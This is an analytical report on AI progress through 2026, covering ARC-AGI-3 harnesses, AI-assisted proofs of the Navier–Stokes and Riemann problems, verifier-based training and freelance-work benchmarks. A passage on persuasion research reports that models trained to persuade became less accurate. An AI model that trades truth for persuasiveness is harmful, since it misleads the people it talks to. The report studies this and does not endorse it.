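| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| December 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by Poetiq | 54% | $30 a task |
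| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The early figures come from a statement by Chollet that Willison quotes, and the ARC-AGI-2 figures come from ARC Prize. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Scores on different versions aren't comparable, because only ARC-AGI-3 accounts for efficiency.

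For four years the leading LLMs did worse on ARC-AGI-1 than a much simpler program that had won a 2020 competition. The program solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. LLMs overtook it when they began to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this change with giving them their first real ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, although a co-founder of the organisation that published the paper had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

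ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for about five years. ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a score of 99.9% in 162 days.

Astra's two runs covered 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but does run through companies' servers. Each game cost about $340 with the Provider Adapter and $475 with the Standard harness. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. By this comparison, Astra learned in fewer moves than people but cost around 20 times as much, although the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall quickly.

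### What Astra could remember

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the conversation gets long, it also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

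OpenAI had examined the official harness in July, after Sol's low scores puzzled its staff. They found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 screens at most. The sixth level of a game called vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness would drop the model's first moves before it finished the level.

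Astra's results at different effort settings show how much the Provider Adapter mattered. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while the cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because a model that plays better makes fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's fuller record of the game may have helped more. A run with only one of these two features switched on would show which mattered more.

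The effort settings may also explain a discrepancy that Live Science reported. OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the highest-scoring setting. This is selective reporting, but it raised the score by only 1.3 points.

Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 96% figure comes from the Provider Adapter run, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The result is remarkable because the games came without instructions. But it probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat, because testers earned bonuses for solving games within a 90-minute session. This gave them more reason to save time than moves, and trying a key is often quicker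 than working out what it will do.

### Whether memory belongs to the system under test

OpenAI argues that memory should count because its models are trained with their reasoning preserved and work that way in its products. Turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. Few people would say that a test measures the ability to learn a game if it erases the player's reasoning after each move.

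ARC Prize kept harnesses out of the official results because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence rather than that of the people who designed the software around it. A harness can contain strategies for ARC-AGI-3 that are useless anywhere else, and one that only replays human moves scores 100% on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future AGI systems will not need "task-specific external handholding".

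Preserved reasoning and summaries don't fit that description, because they would help just as much with a long programming job. The paper also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their products. Its example was chain-of-thought, having a model write out its reasoning, which began as an outside technique and became part of OpenAI's o1. So the Provider Adapter is fairly easy to defend by ARC Prize's own reasoning.

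A better argument for the Standard harness is that it does allow memory, as long as the model decides what to write down. Someone who woke up each morning with no memory of the day before could still learn a job by keeping a good diary, and choosing what to put in it would take intelligence. Astra had this option and scored 62.7%, so it either left out things it needed or wrote them down in a way that didn't help enough. If a system learns well only when software preserves its thoughts and summarises its history, it has a weakness that the 99.9% score doesn't show.

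The Standard harness is also needed to compare models. Many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter's features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they tripled its score on the semi-private games, Sol would reach about 23%, still far behind Astra.

Live Science says rival developers cannot access the adapter, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. These accounts can both be true if anyone can use the features with OpenAI's models but rivals cannot use them with their own.

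The adapter score is better evidence of whether an AI can learn an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize has decided to publish both from now on.

### Harnesses made for particular games

*ARC-AGI-3* supports its policy with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The paper presents this as clear evidence that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

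Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team worked on, so the harness seems to have worked on one new game and failed on another. This is better evidence that harnesses are unreliable than that they work only on familiar games.

Companies have since reported much higher scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% officially, and TNW reports that the same model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, which are easier and can be studied beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating scores on these games as progress toward AGI. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, also had to use the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use.

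### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the model the best his organisation had tested, but added that ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports ARC Prize's further point that each game has a fixed goal, whereas the real world is open-ended. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

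This follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Fifty-five games are a tiny sample of the skills people can learn, and limiting them to core knowledge excludes most of what people learn in practice, such as languages and trades. Failing ARC-AGI-3 would show that a system wasn't AGI, but passing would only remove one reason to think it wasn't.

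Sceptics of ARC Prize can fairly complain that it has moved the goalposts. In 2019 Chollet presented the first ARC as a measure of general fluid intelligence like that of humans. LLMs have since mastered it, but nobody at ARC Prize has declared that they have such intelligence. ARC Prize replies that the series measures the gap between AI and people, so each new version has to test what remains of that gap. In December 2024 Chollet said that AGI would have arrived once it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, how long each version lasts is more informative than any one score, and the latest lasted less than six months.

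Soon after ARC-AGI-3 came out, when every model scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in the harness that ARC Prize considers neutral. If Chollet's test is right, the strong claim that there has been no progress is false.

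He appears to have accepted this himself. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), drawing on a report in The Decoder, says that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward. The magazine doesn't give the new date, so its account shows that one well-informed critic changed his mind but can't be used to check his forecast later.

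ARC Prize says its benchmarks must advance as AI does, which implies that ARC-AGI-3 will have a successor. Based on the limits ARC Prize describes in ARC-AGI-3, the successor might, for example, include environments that change unpredictably or have no single goal.

### Whether Astra had practised on similar games

*ARC-AGI-3* raises the concern that models may do well on ARC puzzles because they have had practice. A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think presented ARC grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC data was evidently well represented in its training, so the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. People have discussed the puzzles online for years, so this doesn't prove that Google trained the model to solve them.

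A company can prepare a model for the private puzzles without ever seeing one. It can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. After millions of these, a private puzzle would hardly be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it.

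Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how little general ability a high score on ARC-AGI-1 requires. The company's researchers trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, which is about what o3 scored on the semi-private tasks. It solved only 17% of ARC-AGI-2's tasks, so much of the skill it had learned did not transfer to the newer puzzles.

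ARC Prize tried to protect ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. It also checked that the games were distinct from each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. These precautions make training on the public games less useful, but they can't stop a company from generating thousands of its own games, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did. Each official test also sends the semi-private games to the developer's servers, which the paper says creates a small risk of leakage. OpenAI's models had played those games several times before Astra did.

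ARC Prize also receives money from five AI laboratories that sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. A panel of academics audits its testing. ARC Prize's refusal to endorse OpenAI's conclusion suggests that the sponsors don't control what it says.

Some evidence from other games suggests a broader ability. OpenAI's July report describes Sol beating a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of advice about the original online, so the model had some relevant knowledge to start with. The best test would be to give Astra new games made by people outside ARC Prize, in a different format, and see whether it still needed fewer moves than first-time human players.

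### Seeing the grid and planning a move

The scores may depend on perception as well as the ability to learn. People see shapes on the screen, while a model using the standard interface receives thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the low scores in spring 2026 understated how well models could reason, and part of the later rise came from models getting better at reading grids.

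ARC Prize had rejected this explanation because Opus 4.6, with the Duke harness, scored 97.1% on the variant of TR87 in the same format. That result shows that the model could read at least one game, but not that it could read BP35, where it scored zero with or without the harness.

### What the closed games leave out

Every ARC-AGI-3 game stays paused until the player acts. The player has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo, and gets a clear signal when a level is complete. Few jobs have any of these features. A nurse on a busy ward has to act before she has finished thinking, can't undo most of what she does, and may not find out for days whether she was right.

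Marcus expects Astra to do best in fields where a program can check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this prediction, because its games always indicate when the player has completed a level. Testers could gradually make the games less tidy, for example by letting an action fail one time in ten, or by removing the signal and asking the player to say when it thinks it has finished. If Astra's score fell gradually, that would suggest its ability to learn is general but imperfect, whereas a sudden collapse would suggest that this ability depends on the games being tidy.

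### Whether Astra keeps what it learns

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game. A player who works out in level 1 that a tile changes the symbol needs to remember it in level 4, and Astra can do this. But its weights don't change as it plays, and the harnesses give it memory of only the current game, so after 55 games it is no better prepared for the 56th than it was for the first. People usually get better at a type of game with practice, and they would still remember much of ls20 a week later.

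This is the lack of continual learning that Sutton criticizes. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and it is unclear whether a skill that disappears at the end of the session counts as acquired. This matters little for a task that takes an afternoon, but a great deal for a job that someone learns over a year.

ARC Prize could measure this with its existing games. It could let a system play all 55 in a row, keeping whatever notes it makes, and check whether the system needs fewer moves relative to people in the last ten games than in the first ten. Astra's official score with the Provider Adapter has little room to improve, so the comparison would have to use the number of moves.

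## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields

Every ARC-AGI-3 game signals when the player has finished a level. Mathematics offers a better signal, because a computer can check each step of a proof. In 2026, AI systems helped to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades, including the Riemann Hypothesis. These results are strong evidence of progress toward AGI if the same ability works on contracts and diagnoses, but much weaker evidence if it depends on a computer being able to check each step.

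### Why mathematics suits current training

In Lean, a mathematician writes a proof as a computer program. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, she would write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects an argument that sounds right but skips a step. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

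This gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. Suppose a model attempts a theorem 16 times and the kernel accepts two of the attempts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 0.125. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting this average from its reward, so accepted attempts get +0.875 and rejected ones get −0.125.

If every attempt at a theorem fails, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing, so hard theorems take many attempts. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a 99.3% chance in 5,000. Lean can check 5,000 attempts without anyone reading them. But a lawyer would need about two and a half years to check 5,000 draft contracts at an hour each, and a doctor might wait months to learn whether a single diagnosis was right.

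Companies can use another AI model as the judge, but a fallible judge causes a different problem. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and also 5% of the bad ones:

| 5,000 attempts | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 1 time in 1,000, perfect checker | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Model right 1 time in 1,000, fallible judge | 5 | 250 | 2% |
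| Model right half the time, fallible judge | 2,500 | 125 | 95% |

When the model is usually wrong, nearly every answer a fallible judge accepts is also wrong, and training reinforces those mistakes. Requiring three such judges to agree would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 2% to about 89% if their errors were independent, but all three will often accept the same plausible mistake.

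This explains much of the unevenness in AI progress. A rough judge can improve a model at work it already does fairly well, such as drafting a routine clause, but only a strict checker can pick out a rare insight. Current training should therefore produce more striking results in mathematics and programming than in law or medicine. A separate question is whether skills a model learned with a checker are also useful without one.

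### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

In May, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by an LLM. In July, Anthropic's top model found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry. Larger results followed, including results on two of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

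| Announced | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" with an outside force | Checked in Lean; no verdict from the Clay Institute that month |
| 6 October | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs; the rest may contain errors |
| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge: blow-up without an outside force | 79-page paper; a numerical certificate it relies on was still unreleased days later |
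| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude: Riemann Hypothesis | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities; no complete, reviewed account for human readers |

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by density), *ν* its viscosity and **f** any outside force. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blow-up. It comes in four versions, and OpenAI's result settles the two that allow a smooth outside force. Solving any one version qualifies for the prize, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) notes that this doesn't settle the others.

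OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It gave an unreleased model different versions of each open problem. According to OpenAI, the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, according to the company statement that Willison quotes. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

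Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related work. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with a smooth external force. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that, as far as Buckmaster knew, almost nobody else was using. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, pressed him to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck calls the allegations false.

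OpenAI says none of its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method, but Scientific American reports that the model's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's.

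The dispute affects how much the result shows about the model. A system that found the approach by itself is more impressive than one that learned it from a customer's drafts. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful, because it suggests that the effort might succeed. But neither the drafts nor a rumour would explain the whole result, because the pair's August proof was for the simpler equations.

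### The October manuscripts

Williams counts 706 significant results in OpenAI's October release, which came from the same unreleased model. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He said the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had not put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

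Without the failure rate, which OpenAI withheld, the release doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have a real part of ½. If true, this limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1, which gives a looser limit.

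On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement endorsed by the organisations that maintain the software. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

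A proof checker confirms only that the code proves the formal statement written in it, so people also had to check that this statement was the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had done so, but the joint statement explicitly certifies both the formal statement and the proof. The formal statement matches the definition already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately found that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

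The Clay Institute's rules for awarding its prize require that a solution be published, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. According to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), the institute's president said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided about the prize.

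### Who contributed which ideas

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One argument, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity (roughly, how many times a polynomial has the same root), which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

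Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. In that setting, he and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of a thousand lifts. Each lift would take the place of multiplicity. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as this one and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

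By this account, Alpöge supplied the strategy and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps. The final stage of the work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. This is only one participant's account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not released his prompts or his computing budget. The prompts would show other mathematicians how specific his guidance was.

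### Shortening the proof and explaining it

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines of code, and a more readable one with about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the main theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8%. Sernau's team replaced each definition with its full content, looked for ways to simplify the resulting long argument, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed new mathematical arguments. Claude wrote all the code while people gave directions and suggestions, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version with several tools and found no errors.

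The 76,000 lines of Lean do not explain the proof. Many reports said a written proof would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Rubinstein has summarised the main argument in 15 steps, and his longer account was 265 pages and incomplete in late November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two fuller versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed them in full.

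A formal proof's de Bruijn factor is the ratio of its length to that of the human version (Computational Complexity, 2026). The original code has about 10,000 lines for each page of the 1,687-page version, and the compact code has 45. Most of the original code's length therefore came from inefficiency, not from the difficulty of the mathematics.

### Marcus's objections

Marcus objects in his essay on the proof that AI could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician, and Alpöge's account supports this. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. But OpenAI's agents seem to have had much less guidance on Navier–Stokes, unless the disputed drafts helped them. The need for an expert is also stronger evidence against autonomy than against generality, since a junior lawyer who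 needs supervision can still be good at many kinds of legal work.

Marcus also stresses that other fields have nothing like Mathlib, whose more than two million lines took hundreds or thousands of people several years to write. However, ITHome reports that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including mature theories that Mathlib lacked. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to build much of the library they needed, so a missing library may be less of an obstacle than Marcus suggests. The lack of a checker is a bigger obstacle, because no program can confirm each addition to a library of medical judgements as Lean could for the mathematical library.

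He wrote that the proof had not yet produced any new techniques or concepts, but two days after the announcement it was too early to tell. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a solution would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Rubinstein's analysis finds a surprising connection between prime numbers, elliptic curves and theta functions, so the proof may meet Tao's second condition but not the first. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its formal proof assumes three outside results, and reviewers still have to confirm that these match the published theorems.

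Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest of his arguments if it is about the machine, because IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions about tax. It is stronger as a comparison of methods. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of moves under fixed rules, and an AI that can try thousands of arguments and discard the invalid ones has a similar advantage. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a better contract. Researchers could test whether the training behind the proof helps with such tasks.

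### Yudkowsky's view that anything testable will follow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet weapons-grade but may be enriched further by the same process.

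Yudkowsky also responds to the suspicion that AI companies choose famous problems that happen to be easy for their systems. He points out that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reply about cherry-picking within mathematics, but naming a mathematical problem in advance doesn't make it a test of ability in other fields.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that progress depends on being able to test the results, but they disagree about how widely that is possible. Some AI research is easy to test, because a program can measure how fast code runs or how well a model predicts text. Other parts are harder to test, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or designing a useful evaluation, which models failed to do for METR in November. Alexandr Wang claims that models already have enough raw intelligence for nearly every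 field, which goes further than Yudkowsky's claim because it doesn't depend on whether results can be tested.

Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The training explanation helps account for this, because no program can judge whether a seating plan will satisfy the family.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, only on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of task. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, but those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. The researchers also compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other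 areas.

In the earlier example of a laboratory preparing for a test, *k* stood for the general ability gained from test preparation. In this experiment, *k* was positive for one training method and could be negative for another. This is direct evidence against the idea that mathematical training never helps elsewhere. But the other areas tested included science questions and programming, which also have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains extend to fields without them.

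### Writing, forecasting, law and persuasion

AI was more help in finding the new proofs than in explaining them clearly. Buckmaster called the AI-written proof of his Euler result "the most horrendous" he had seen and planned to rewrite it. Alpöge wrote that he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to the Riemann Hypothesis and couldn't produce anything readable. Since the subject was the same in both tasks, a likely reason for the difference is that Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is readable. The difference may be shrinking, since Claude wrote the documentation for the more readable version and helped Rubinstein with his account.

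Forecasting is an intermediate case, because the correct answers eventually become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. In results from October 2025, expert human forecasters scored 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.131 for GPT-4.

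Models had therefore improved at forecasting, but GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length. Its lead seems to have come from something other than training on checkable problems, perhaps its large size. The institute's trend line reached the experts' level around November 2026, so these scores may no longer reflect the gap.

Mowshowitz reports a bad forecast by Claude. When asked how likely a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It hadn't considered that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. One question can't measure forecasting ability, and human forecasters were badly wrong too, but the mistake suggests caution about inferring good judgement from mathematical skill.

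In law, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks, some without AI and others with one of two AI tools. One tool, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, improved the analysis in the students' work, whereas earlier research with GPT-4 had found little improvement in quality. It also introduced some invented facts or sources. One would expect these results if reasoning skills carry over but accuracy in every detail does not, though o1-preview also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

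Persuasion has no correct answers, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Part of this training used a second model to predict which reply would be most convincing. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which shows the risk of rewarding something other than the truth. Models can therefore improve quickly in a field without an automatic check when developers train them for it directly, but this is not transfer from mathematics.

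These results support Marcus's view that gains outside mathematics are smaller and less reliable. They count against his comparison with Deep Blue, which could only play chess, because AI also helped students analyse a legal complaint. They don't support Wang, and they test little of Yudkowsky's claim, which is about things that people can definitely test. All three studies are from 2025, so they can't show how far the ability behind the 2026 proofs carries over to other fields.

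### Where a good test is missing

Biology and medicine are harder to judge. Exam questions in biology have an answer key, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can choose a good experiment. Experiments can check a model's ideas, but they are slow and their results are noisy. A laboratory that ran 100 week-long experiments at a time would finish 5,200 in a year, about as many attempts as the example above gave to one difficult theorem. Hindustan Times adds that in medicine or materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

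Comparing one year's model with the next can't show whether practice on proofs improves work in other fields, because the newer model has usually also been trained on more data and with more computing power. A company could separate these causes by keeping a copy of a model from just before its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It would give that copy and the fully trained model the same unpublished patient records and contract disputes, and ask specialists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The specialists would also need to record serious errors separately, because a model that analyses a case more deeply but invents a precedent might get a better average grade and still be less reliable.

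## Whether higher scores lead to more useful work

Some critics argue that if AI systems were becoming generally intelligent, they would already be doing far more paid work. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models do well on very hard evaluations while their economic impact lags dramatically behind. A month later, Patel argued that businesses would rush to pay for an AI that could do everything knowledge workers do. It would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, but AI companies earn only a tiny fraction of that. Patel concluded that the models lack abilities that human workers have.

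This is a reasonable argument against the claim that AGI is already here. It doesn't show that AI has made no progress toward AGI, because that depends on whether the amount of work AI can do is growing. The argument also assumes that people quickly put a capable system to use and that the benefits then show up in what they produce.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed and the freelancer's finished product. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Many involve design, video, audio or architecture.

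The agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Judges found poor quality in almost half of the deliverables and missing parts in more than a third. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files. Many of these are basic mistakes that a freelancer would notice by opening the file.

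The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues also audited the deliverables that judges had passed, which protects better against inflated scores.

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved this rate, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra.

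Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had these advantages, so the comparison between them is fairer, although the testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50.

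That budget helps explain why a higher score might not lead to much more paid work. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit. But a client would also have to pay someone to check the deliverables, since only one in six is acceptable.

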